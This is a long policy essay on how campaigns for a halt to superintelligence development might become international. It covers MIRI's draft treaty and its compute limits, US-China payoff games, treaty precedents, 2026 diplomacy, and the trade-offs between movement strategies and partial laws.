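If a campaign or an accident led the United States to stop training stronger AI systems, a Chinese company would soon catch up. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated the delay at about six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. A campaign could achieve all its goals in one country and barely delay superintelligence, so groups that want a halt also need a plan for making it international.

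### Three starting points

ControlAI wants individual countries to ban the deliberate development of superintelligence and license other advanced AI work, until enough have done so to press for a treaty. Its British bill appeals to governments' concern for their own security. ControlAI's founder, Miotti, had already co-written *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft moratorium that borrows from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. In *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Miotti, Gabriel Alfour and two colleagues describe an intermediate stage in which a coalition of countries would treat any attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to its members and put growing economic pressure on whoever kept trying.

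PauseAI wants a few countries to start treaty talks at a summit and let others join. It would also try to stop the supply of AI chips.

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its draft agreement describes how an international treaty might start with the two leading powers, the United States and China. They would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure, and begin tracking AI chips within their borders. They would then open secure channels between senior officials and tell each other about major training runs in advance. After that, they would negotiate limits, jointly test ways to verify compliance, and sign an agreement that other countries could join.

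| Route | First step | Next step | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | One country bans superintelligence | Others copy the ban and form a coalition | The United States and China stay outside |
| PauseAI's treaty | A few countries open talks | More countries sign | The same |
| PauseAI's chip halt | A company or government cuts off supply | Training slows everywhere | Developers use the chips they already own |
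| MIRI | The United States and China share information | They agree limits and bring in other countries | Either government prefers to race |

### What MIRI's draft would require

The draft measures training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes.

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it, and officials monitor it |
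| More than 10²³ operations of further training on an existing model | Banned |
| Any training above 10²⁴ | Banned |

These limits are low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and by then companies had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ operations. Under the limits, people could keep using such models, but no company could train a new one with that much computation. Stop AI, by contrast, wants governments to destroy such models.

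Inspectors would enforce the limits mainly by keeping track of chips, which are much harder to hide than software. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move their chips to a monitored facility. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, a hidden group of 16 would pass 10²² operations in 18 days but need five years to reach 10²⁴. Intelligence agencies and police would look for undeclared chips using sales records, electricity consumption and tip-offs. Inspectors would also watch the few factories that make new chips.

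Limiting the number of chips would not be enough for long. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the training needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. To give the same protection, the limit of 16 chips would have to fall just as fast, reaching a single chip in about two and a half years. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers. To avoid this, the draft also restricts research on more efficient training methods and better AI chips. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, few enough that governments could check compliance by interviewing them and protecting whistleblowers.

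A council, at first only the United States and China, would make decisions unanimously. Members could impose sanctions on a country that tried to build superintelligence and, as a last resort, attack the facility. A member could leave after giving 12 months' notice, during which it would have to help the others ensure it kept no means of building superintelligence. A government that was leaving in order to build superintelligence seems unlikely to cooperate with this.

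Scher and colleagues accept that their plan would give up the United States' lead and useful AI, and would create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They think the AI race is more dangerous in every way that matters, partly because it could leave ten or fewer people in control of superintelligence.

The draft is also out of date. It was meant to be sufficient if governments adopted it in 2025, before AI could do much AI research. Once models can do that research, governments have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones. Models already do some AI research, so a treaty signed in 2027 would probably need these more intrusive controls.

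### Two games

Whether a government would sign a treaty depends on what it expects from racing to build superintelligence. Suppose two governments each value a joint halt at 100. Without a catastrophe, if only one builds it, that government gets 150 and the other gets 40, and if both build it, each gets 70. A catastrophe leaves both with 0 and is equally likely whether one or both build it. The numbers are invented, but their order is plausible for a government that fears its rival.

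If both think racing carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, they face these payoffs, with A's first:

| | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 100, 100 | 36, 135 |
| **A races** | 135, 36 | 63, 63 |

A gets more by racing whether B stops (135 rather than 100) or races (63 rather than 36). The same is true of B, so both race and get 63 each, although each would get 100 if both stopped. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to stop is worthless unless something punishes whoever breaks it.

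If both put the risk at 50%, the payoffs change:

| | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 100, 100 | 20, 75 |
| **A races** | 75, 20 | 35, 35 |

A now prefers to stop if B stops, but would still race if B did. Game theorists call this an assurance game. If *p* is A's estimate of the chance that B will stop, stopping is A's best choice when

100*p* + 20(1 − *p*) > 75*p* + 35(1 − *p*),

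which simplifies to *p* > 0.375. A has to be at least 38% confident in B. The confidence it needs depends heavily on how dangerous it thinks racing is:

| Risk of catastrophe from racing | Confidence needed before stopping |
|---|---|
| 10% | No confidence is enough |
| 35% | 89% |
| 40% | 64% |
| 50% | 38% |
| 80% | 8% |

With these payoffs, the prisoner's dilemma holds until the perceived risk exceeds one third. Scher and colleagues write that even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to motivate a halt. That would be enough for a government that valued winning at less than about 111, but not for one that valued it at 150. Much of the disagreement between campaigners and the officials who want to win the race could therefore be about the value of winning as well as the risk.

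Most campaigners think governments already face a coordination problem but don't know it. MIRI describes the AI race in these terms, and its books and ControlAI's briefings try to get leaders to see the risk as MIRI does.

A treaty can also change the payoffs without changing anyone's mind about the risk. At a 10% risk, sanctions that cut the payoff from racing alone from 135 to 90 would turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which a government should stop if it is at least 73% confident that its rival will stop too. Inspections also help, by revealing cheating early enough for the other side to resume its own work. If inspections raised the payoff from stopping alone from 20 to 30 in the second game, the confidence needed would fall from 38% to 17%.

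Persuading one government isn't enough to change the AI race, even if a campaign convinces everyone in Washington. If one government puts the risk from AI at 50% and another puts it at 10%, the second will race whatever the first does, and the first will race too if it knows this.

### Negotiating abroad and at home

In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a game played at two tables. He argued that a leader must find a deal that both foreign governments and enough people at home will accept. He called the deals acceptable at home a country's win-set. Two countries can agree only where their win-sets overlap.

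American campaigners can do a lot in domestic politics. A treaty needs the support of two thirds of the Senate, and in 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate agreement that placed no limits on developing countries. President Clinton never asked it to ratify the Kyoto Protocol, which placed none on China. An organised constituency for an AI treaty could make ratification possible and make it politically harder for a later president to withdraw. But supporters who reject everything short of a full pause would narrow the range of agreements that could be ratified.

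Putnam also noticed that a negotiator gains from having voters who are hard to satisfy, because he can say they would reject worse terms. So if Americans badly wanted an AI treaty and Chinese leaders were indifferent, China could hold out for weaker inspections.

China does not allow independent groups to organise marches or collect politicians' pledges, so campaigners mostly cannot use the methods in the earlier sections there. Its leaders still have to satisfy people at home, including party officials, the security services and large companies. Scientists are probably the campaigners' best way of reaching those leaders. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), Matthew Evangelista credits meetings between Western and Soviet scientists with helping to persuade Soviet leaders to limit nuclear tests and missile defences. In March 2024 Andrew Yao, one of China's most eminent computer scientists, met Yoshua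 Bengio and others in Beijing and signed a joint statement on AI systems that nobody should build.

Foreign demands can also help a faction that already wants to act. Putnam's main example is the 1978 economic summit in Bonn, where West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy and the United States agreed to let domestic oil prices rise. Some officials in each government had already wanted these policies, and they prevailed because other countries asked for them. An American offer might similarly help Chinese officials who worry about losing control of AI, if there are enough of them.

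The protests against nuclear weapons in the early 1980s show the value and the limits of campaigning on only one side of the Cold War. About a million people marched in New York in June 1982, and millions more marched in Western Europe against new American missiles. The United States began deploying the missiles in 1983 anyway. In 1987, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to scrap that class of missile. The marches had given Western governments a reason to negotiate, but they had little to do with Gorbachev's rise to power, and the treaty would have been very unlikely without him.

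### What a middle power can compel

Britain can control what AI companies do on its territory. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so a ban like the one in Alex Sobel's bill would affect one of the leading developers directly. Google could respond by moving the work to California, where Parliament has no power over it.

Britain has more influence as a host. At Bletchley Park in 2023, it got both the United States and China to sign a declaration that recognised the possibility of catastrophic harm from AI but committed them to almost nothing.

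Some smaller countries have stronger leverage because they are home to companies that AI chip production depends on. PauseAI exaggerates when it claims that Nvidia alone could halt the industry, because Google designs its own AI chips and Anthropic trains models on them. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes nearly all the most advanced chips for both Nvidia and Google, so a halt there would affect the industry within months. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that makes the machines needed to print such chips. If it stopped selling them, factories would keep using their existing machines until those machines needed repairs.

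None of these companies could switch off chips already in data centres. A developer that could buy no more chips would still have its existing ones, and if training keeps getting three times more efficient each year, those chips would do the work of three times as many a year later. A chip halt would slow the race considerably but not end it. It would be most effective combined with MIRI's plan to find and monitor existing chips, which needs the great powers' cooperation.

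A government that tried to impose a chip halt could expect retaliation. Taiwan depends on the United States for its defence, and ASML's machines contain American components. Washington has already used its influence over ASML to keep the company's best machines out of China, and could presumably use it against a Dutch government that cut off American customers. The Netherlands faced a smaller conflict of this kind in 2025, when it took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips. China blocked exports of Nexperia's products, European carmakers began to run short of chips, and the Dutch suspended their order within two months.

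A coalition that included Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would be harder to punish than any one of them. Britain could bring its experience in testing AI models. But nearly all these countries rely on American protection, so they would be risking their security to stop a danger that the United States considers manageable.

### How well the precedents fit

PauseAI cites the treaties on blinding laser weapons and on CFCs, the gases that damaged the ozone layer. MIRI's draft treaty borrows most from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The 2017 nuclear ban treaty is the closest precedent for a treaty that smaller countries start on their own.

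| Treaty | Verification | Cost of complying | Great powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs (1987) | National reports, and scientists who measure the gases in the air | Moderate, because industry could make substitutes | All joined |
| NPT (1968) | International inspectors check nuclear material | High for countries that wanted a bomb, low for the five that were allowed to keep theirs | All five joined |
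| Blinding lasers (1995) | None | Very low, because few armies wanted them | The United States, China and Russia joined |
| Nuclear ban (2017) | Inspections of civilian material, but no agreed system for dismantling weapons | Almost none for its members, which had no nuclear weapons | No nuclear-armed country joined |

The Montreal Protocol, the agreement on CFCs, is the most useful precedent because it changed countries' incentives. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside. Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that this made joining the better choice for each country once enough others had joined. But AI companies have no substitute for a more capable model, whereas substitutes for CFCs were on the way and DuPont, the largest producer, expected to sell them.

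Cheating on CFCs was also easy to detect. In 2018 scientists found that the amount of one banned CFC in the atmosphere was falling too slowly, and they later traced much of the excess to eastern China. Emissions then dropped. A secret training run leaves no such trace in the air, although a large one needs a lot of electricity.

Scher and colleagues cite the ban on blinding lasers as a precedent for preventing a dangerous new technology. But the ban's first article only forbids countries from using or transferring these weapons. Countries may still develop them, and a ban that allowed development would come too late for superintelligence.

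The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has 191 members and probably kept many countries from building a bomb. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea left and tested a weapon. The world survived those failures, but MIRI thinks it would not survive a single superintelligence. The NPT also let the strongest countries keep the weapons everyone else gave up, while an AI treaty would ask the most from the two leading countries. American and Soviet missile treaties are better precedents in this respect, since both sides accepted limits and let inspectors in. Each side still had enough weapons to deter the other from cheating, but a country might have no way to deter a rival that broke an AI treaty and built superintelligence.

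The 1972 treaty against biological weapons had no inspections, so the Soviet Union was able to sign it and then secretly build the largest biological weapons programme in history.

The nuclear ban treaty is a worrying precedent for PauseAI. In 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt it and the campaign behind it won the Nobel Peace Prize, but the nuclear powers boycotted the negotiations and have kept their weapons. Supporters hope the treaty will stigmatise nuclear weapons over time, but AI campaigners think they have much less time.

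### Diplomacy in 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI at three meetings in 2026. In Beijing in May, they agreed to begin talks on AI safety (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). In Washington in September, they set up a formal dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

The American name for these talks, the Super Intelligence Dialogue, could easily mislead a campaigner into thinking they are specifically about superintelligence. Trump dislikes the word "artificial" and calls all AI "super intelligence", while the Chinese announcement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), calls the talks an AI dialogue. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation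 and competition* (2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

At their third meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks mentioned this, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither government had explained how it would work. If the agreement holds, it extends a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but it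 does not limit what AI either country trains.

In MIRI's plan, the incident channel belongs to the second stage, but much of the first stage is still missing. Neither government has announced a joint promise to keep AI away from critical infrastructure or a joint system for tracking chips. The campaigns also can't claim much credit for the dialogue, because the two governments had agreed to talk in May, although the dialogue was announced soon after the calls for a slowdown in September.

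The two governments competed throughout. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

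UN Secretary-General António Guterres has come closer to the campaigners' view. In September he warned that isolated, unverifiable pauses would not solve the problem, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, he asked countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. But he leaves office at the end of December, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), so someone else will have to hold governments to that deadline. Guterres also can't force the United States or China to act, because both have a veto in the Security Council.

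The Barbados summit revealed another difficulty for a treaty. Participants wanted shared pools of AI chips so that poorer countries could build and use AI themselves, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Many governments would see strict limits on chips as a way for rich countries to keep AI to themselves. Scher and colleagues suggest offering members access to computing power for permitted uses, which could give poorer countries a reason to join.

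The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November, also lacks the signatories that matter most. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, so signing would have required little of them. Their absence suggests that a binding pause is still far off.

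### Whether China would stop

The most common objection to a pause is that China would keep developing AI, openly or in secret, and win the race. People who believe this think China is in the first game, in which it races whatever the United States does.

Campaigners reply that they aren't asking the United States to stop alone. Under MIRI's draft, both countries would stop together, monitor each other through their own intelligence agencies, and have inspectors present at training runs. Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft, compares this to former rivals forming a defensive coalition against a common threat. The Allies of the Second World War were such a coalition, but the Soviet Union joined them only after Germany had invaded it, whereas governments would have to form this one before any attack.

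Campaigners also argue that the Chinese Communist Party has more reason than most governments to fear a machine it can't control. China's policy partly supports this argument. Its regulators make companies register chatbots before offering them to the public, and a safety framework published in 2025 lists loss of control among AI's dangers. China proposed a global AI cooperation organisation the same year. In September 2026, China called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

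Other evidence suggests that China is racing. Its rules on chatbots mostly govern what they may tell the public, and the government wants AI in nearly every part of the economy by 2030. Alibaba's chief executive announced in 2025 that the company was aiming for superintelligence. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few of the American chips they were still allowed to buy, because China was trying to build its own. A country planning to stop would have less reason to build its own chips, though American restrictions are enough to explain the effort.

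Xi Jinping's calls for human control of AI are weak evidence of whether China would join a treaty, because a country that is behind gains if the leading country slows down. China's record on arms control is mixed. It accepts inspectors under the chemical weapons treaty, but in 2020 it refused to join the United States and Russia in talks on limiting nuclear arsenals because its own was much smaller. It could refuse limits on AI chips on the same grounds.

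An offer of a joint halt with inspections would reveal far more about China's intentions than its speeches do, because Chinese leaders would have to accept foreign inspectors in their data centres or explain why they refused. As long as Trump rejects global rules, Xi can support human control of AI without having to make that choice.

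## Whether the strategies help or hinder one another

To get the United States to offer China a joint halt, campaigners would need a president willing to propose one and a Senate willing to ratify it. Briefings, marches, condemnation and draft laws could all help bring that about. But the groups behind them compete for money and attention, and outsiders often judge one group by another's behaviour. PauseAI believes the groups mostly help one another because each does a different job.

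### Four roles in a movement

The idea comes from Bill Moyer, an American activist who had worked on Martin Luther King's campaign in Chicago. In 1978 he met anti-nuclear protesters in New England who thought they had failed, although they had made nuclear power a national issue. The meeting led him to develop a theory of how movements succeed, which he set out in *Doing Democracy* (2001). He thought a movement needed people in four roles, and could stall if one role was missing or crowded out the others. Da Rui and Fournes apply the roles to AI safety.

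| Role | Job | Who does it, according to PauseAI |
|---|---|---|
| Citizen | Makes concern about the problem normal | Worried members of the public, science communicators, experts such as Geoffrey Hinton, researchers who leave AI companies |
| Rebel | Forces the issue onto the agenda from outside | Groups that draw on general hostility to AI |
| Change agent | Organises the majority and builds coalitions | PauseAI |
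| Reformer | Gets the demand into law | ControlAI and MIRI |

Da Rui and Fournes expect most readers to call PauseAI a rebel because it holds protests, but they say it protests to show politicians how many people care. They also say that all the roles, including the rebel, need one another. Still, they plan to keep PauseAI away from general anti-AI feeling and won't ally with anyone they expect to encourage violence.

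Moyer's scheme has been called a rule of thumb, and its roles are so broad that almost anything a group does fits one of them. Assigning each group a role therefore doesn't show that the groups help one another. It is more useful to ask what evidence would count against that claim.

Groups might hinder one another by doing the same job in the same place. PauseAI's German chapter has briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag, and a ControlAI employee also briefs lawmakers in Germany. In Britain, PauseAI UK worked on amendments to a cybersecurity bill that Alex Sobel and ControlAI also tried to amend. ControlAI also gets people on its mailing list to write to lawmakers, which is the kind of work PauseAI describes as its own. This overlap wastes effort if a politician refuses the second meeting, but it is harmless if she takes the subject more seriously after hearing about it twice.

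Another test, suggested by PauseAI, is whether its donors would otherwise have funded equally valuable work. Some probably would have, because its appeal appeared on a forum for people who work on AI safety, and at least one reader there was considering giving to PauseAI US instead.

The most important test is whether each group achieves more where the others are strong. ControlAI collected its British signatures with little help from constituents, so briefings alone can evidently win signatures. Da Rui and Fournes would expect voters to matter more at the harder steps. ControlAI and PauseAI UK could check this from their own records by comparing the 11 MPs who co-sponsored Sobel's amendment with the other MPs who signed the statement. PauseAI's central claim would look weak if the co-sponsors had heard from no more constituents than the others. A higher number would give the claim some support,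 though campaigners may have sent volunteers to the MPs who were already keenest.

There is some evidence that the roles hinder one another. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quotes Dan Hendrycks, who signed the November statement against Anthropic, as saying that numerous AI safety groups agreed with the statement in private but felt unable to sign "without risking relationships or future funding". Moyer might see this as a sensible division of labour, in which reformers protect their access while others condemn the company, but it would not be sensible if so many groups depended on the same relationships that few were left to criticise Anthropic.

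### One issue or a broad alliance

PauseAI and Pull the Plug each supplied about half the marchers at their joint London march in February 2026. Newspapers around the world later used photographs of placards demanding a pause to illustrate general stories about public concern over AI, which benefited PauseAI.

By the end of the year the two groups were marching separately. PauseAI drew about 1,000 people on 21 November, according to both Mills and CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*. Two weeks later, Pull the Plug marched with Extinction Rebellion behind giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Murden (2026) put that crowd in the hundreds in *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech*. Pull the Plug had invited people to join climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union or student blocs.

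Suppose 500 people came in December, and all of them had joined PauseAI's march instead. The crowd would have grown from about 1,000 to 1,500, but the number of marchers who supported a pause would still have been about 1,000. A joint march helps PauseAI only if the larger crowd gets more attention or some of the newcomers come to support a pause. It also makes the crowd less united, and Belgian politicians in Wouters and Walgrave's experiment responded to unity as well as numbers.

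The two groups' demands could also conflict. Pull The Plug's *About Us* says that the group is not against AI and wants the government to fund citizens' assemblies on AI and carry out their decisions. An assembly might well vote for a pause, given how many people want AI to slow down, but it could also reject one. A binding vote would also take the decision away from the MPs whom ControlAI has spent two years briefing.

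Stop AI makes a single demand but gives several reasons for it, including extinction and mass job losses. People can join for different reasons without changing what the group asks for. This becomes a weakness when a government offers less than the group demands, since someone who joined over job losses might accept a guaranteed income, which would do nothing to reduce the risk of extinction.

Food & Water Watch, an environmental group best known for opposing fracking and, more recently, data centres, has gone further towards the campaigns' position than Pull the Plug. Its petition, *Congress: Sponsor the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, supports Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar's bill and cites scientists who put the chance of AI wiping out humanity above 10%. The campaigns for a ban gain an established organisation's members without changing their demand. However, the progressive website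 Daily Kos hosts the petition, so it will mostly reach Democrats.

A broad coalition doesn't guarantee a large turnout. Climate activists and leaders of civil rights groups and national unions founded Irreplaceable, which held a walkout in 50 American cities on 20 October. About two dozen people turned up at OpenAI's San Francisco office, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026). One of their signs read "Water For People, Not Data Centers". An organiser from Stop the AI Race also spoke there, which let his campaign reach a new audience without sharing its own march.

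PauseAI has tried to reach people with other worries through its own campaign, "AI is not just coming for your job". Its French chapter recruited six partner organisations, held demonstrations in three cities and got supporters to send more than 1,000 emails to decision-makers. Because PauseAI chose the demand, it ran less risk of losing control of the message than on a joint march. Judging by these cases, campaigners gain much more from partners who adopt their demand than from partners who only march alongside them in London.

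### A full ban or partial laws

PauseAI UK wants a global pause, but it also campaigns for a law making AI developers liable for the harm their systems cause. It considers this the most useful AI law that Britain could realistically pass soon, and hopes that supporting such laws will give it credibility with politicians.

Liability gives companies a reason to prevent accidents they could afford to pay for. A company worth $1.5 trillion can't pay for a disaster that does $10 trillion of damage, and nobody could sue after human extinction. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has proposed punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. These damages would make companies pay something for the risk of a catastrophe before one happened, but would not stop them from taking the risk.

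In Washington, the choice between a ban and something weaker became much more concrete in late 2026. By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each proposal would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

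| Proposal | How it would work | Republican backing | How close it comes to a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, binding safety standards, liability when models harm outsiders | One member | The regulator could limit how fast AI improves and forbid fully automated AI research |
| MONITOR Act | A licence before any advanced model goes on sale, with tests by independent organisations | None | It mainly controls release, so a company could keep training |
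| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Tests by independent organisations, no binding federal standards | None | It would do the least to slow training |

People who want a ban disagree about whether laws like these would bring it closer. A new regulator would have staff, legal powers and information from inside the companies, all of which a pause would need. But a law could also persuade the public that the government had dealt with the problem.

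Weak regulation can be followed by stronger regulation, as happened with American drug law. After a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 Americans, Congress passed a law in 1938 that required companies to show the Food and Drug Administration evidence that new drugs were safe. The law was weak because a company could start selling a drug after 60 days unless the agency objected. But in 1960 Frances Kelsey, an official at the agency, used it to keep thalidomide off the American market. After the drug was found to have caused thousands of birth defects elsewhere, Congress gave the agency much stronger powers.

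A partial success may have weakened the campaign against nuclear testing. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty to test only underground. This stopped most of the radioactive fallout, which had frightened people more than anything else about the tests. Public interest then collapsed, which the historian Paul Boyer blamed partly on the treaty, and the United States went on to carry out more tests than it had before. Governments did not agree on a complete ban until 1996, and it has still not come into force.

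The drug law gave officials the power to refuse, while the test ban removed the visible harm and let the weapons programmes continue. By that standard, the SAFE AI Act looks more like the drug law. The voluntary safety accord that AI executives signed with President Trump on 29 September looks more like a way of relieving pressure. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills the same month. But the accord didn't end the pressure, and stronger bills followed within ten weeks.

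Readers of da Rui and Fournes's essay also warned that an industry may take over its regulator. Their example was the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress created in 1887 to control the railways. In 1892 a railway lawyer, Richard Olney, advised a client not to fight the commission, because it "satisfies the popular clamor" for supervision while the supervision itself was almost entirely nominal. Congress gave the commission real power over fares in 1906, but campaigners who expect superintelligence soon can't wait 19 years for a regulator to gain such power.

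A federal law could also do harm by overriding stronger state laws. In July, Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought that as written it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws. In October, the press published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the bill might make it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model and could use up the chance to pass a better law. By December, all three major proposals left stronger state laws in place. People who had held out for that seem to have been right, although the summer's accidents strengthened their position.

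Asking for too much can temporarily lead to weaker laws. After California's governor vetoed SB 1047, legislators in several states focused more on transparency and less on liability (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). California passed a milder law instead, but in November 2026 a report for the governor recommended going further, with powers to limit AI self-improvement and order emergency shutdowns. The incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, promised to start working on this with the legislature in January.

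How much a campaigner should fear a partial law depends on how likely a ban would be without that law. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% with no new law, 18% under a partial law and 5% under a ban. The partial law lowers the chance of catastrophe by two percentage points, but it may also make a ban less likely. The table shows how far the chance of a ban could fall before the partial law did more harm than good.

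| Chance of a ban without the partial law | The partial law still helps if that chance stays above |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0% |
| 20% | 8% |
| 30% | 19% |
| 50% | 42% |

Someone who gives a ban a 10% chance should take the partial law even if it rules out a ban entirely, while someone who gives a ban a 50% chance should worry if the law lowers that chance by eight percentage points. These numbers are invented, but differences like this help explain why people with the same fears support different bills.

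Several campaigners have found a compromise. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), an advocacy group in Washington, sent senators a letter from 20 organisations, including the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, signed as an individual. The signatories asked for binding standards, compulsory independent audits and protection for state laws, and called these the minimum they would expect. People who want a halt can honestly sign such a letter, although senators may treat the minimum as all they need to do.

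### A non-partisan cause or a party champion

ARI's signatories also ranged from Public Citizen, on the left, to the conservative Institute for Family Studies. Support in Congress for a ban has come from a narrower range. Sanders spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly, a Washington conference on AI legislation, on 15 September. Eight days later, he presented his bill alongside a fellow progressive in Congress.

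Conservatives in Congress who worry about AI have mostly asked for less. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, was pressing for a vote on the AI bill he had written with Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of an important House committee, said he supported a "kill switch" for models that go rogue.

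The FRONTIER Act shows how hard it is to keep bipartisan support. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the original version in July, according to Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Lori Trahan, a Democrat, then released the revised version without Obernolte or any other Republican, though she and Obernolte were still talking.

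PauseAI stays non-partisan because it wants to grow quickly among people of all political views. Research on how parties influence their voters supports this choice. In *Party over Policy* (2003), Geoffrey Cohen showed liberal and conservative students either a generous welfare plan or a strict one. Their support depended mostly on which party they thought had endorsed the plan, and hardly at all on what it contained. In a 2017 experiment, Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope told some Republicans that President Trump supported a liberal policy and others that he supported a conservative one. On average, both groups moved towards what they thought was his position.

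Voters can also react against the other side's leaders. In the late 1990s, just under half of both Republicans and Democrats said that global warming had begun to have effects. Ten years later, about three quarters of Democrats said so, but only two fifths of Republicans did. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula, in *Party Cues in the News* (2021), traced this gap partly to news coverage of Democratic politicians, whose warnings were followed by growing doubt among Republican voters. If the same happens with AI, speeches by Sanders could put off Republicans even as they win over Democrats.

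In mid-September Trump called the opposition to AI and data centres a "SICK conspiracy", and a week later he told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Roll Call. Voters did not seem to have divided by party by then. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a poll in which 17% of Trump voters and 17% of Kamala Harris voters thought AI was almost certain to destroy humanity. But the poll came out within a day or so of his attack, so most people had probably answered before hearing of it. By late September, Democrats were 22 points more likely than Republicans to tell AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. The questions differ, so this doesn't prove that opinion had moved, but it suggests that the parties disagree more about slowing AI than about fearing it.

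Staying non-partisan also has a drawback, because a campaign that keeps both parties equally friendly gives voters no reason to choose between them on AI. A champion within one party offers voters a clear choice and can put a ban in that party's programme. PauseAI can partly avoid this problem by rewarding individual politicians from both parties, but it then needs organised voters in many places instead of the support of one party's leadership.

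Campaigns seeking an American law have reason to work with both parties. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but Trump can veto what they pass until January 2029, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found little agreement in Congress while he opposed regulation. A ban backed only by Democrats would therefore have to wait until they won the next presidential election, and even then it would probably need some Republican votes in the Senate, where most bills take 60.

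### What each strategy can achieve in time

Whether waiting until 2029 seems reasonable depends on how fast one expects AI to improve. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one third if development continued as it was. Hashim and colleagues wrote that, by some estimates, AI might be able to train a stronger successor without human help as early as the summer of 2027.

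The next table compares two views. One extends Christiano's estimate by assuming the same one-third chance in every later year, which he did not claim. The other assumes a 5% chance each year. The percentages show how likely each strategy is to be ready before superintelligence arrives, assuming nothing slows AI in the meantime.

| Strategy | Rough time needed | One third a year | 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
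| An emergency government order after an accident | 3 months | 90% | 99% |
| A state law that passes in early 2027 | 1 year | 67% | 95% |
| The SAFE AI Act, fully in force | 2 years | 44% | 90% |
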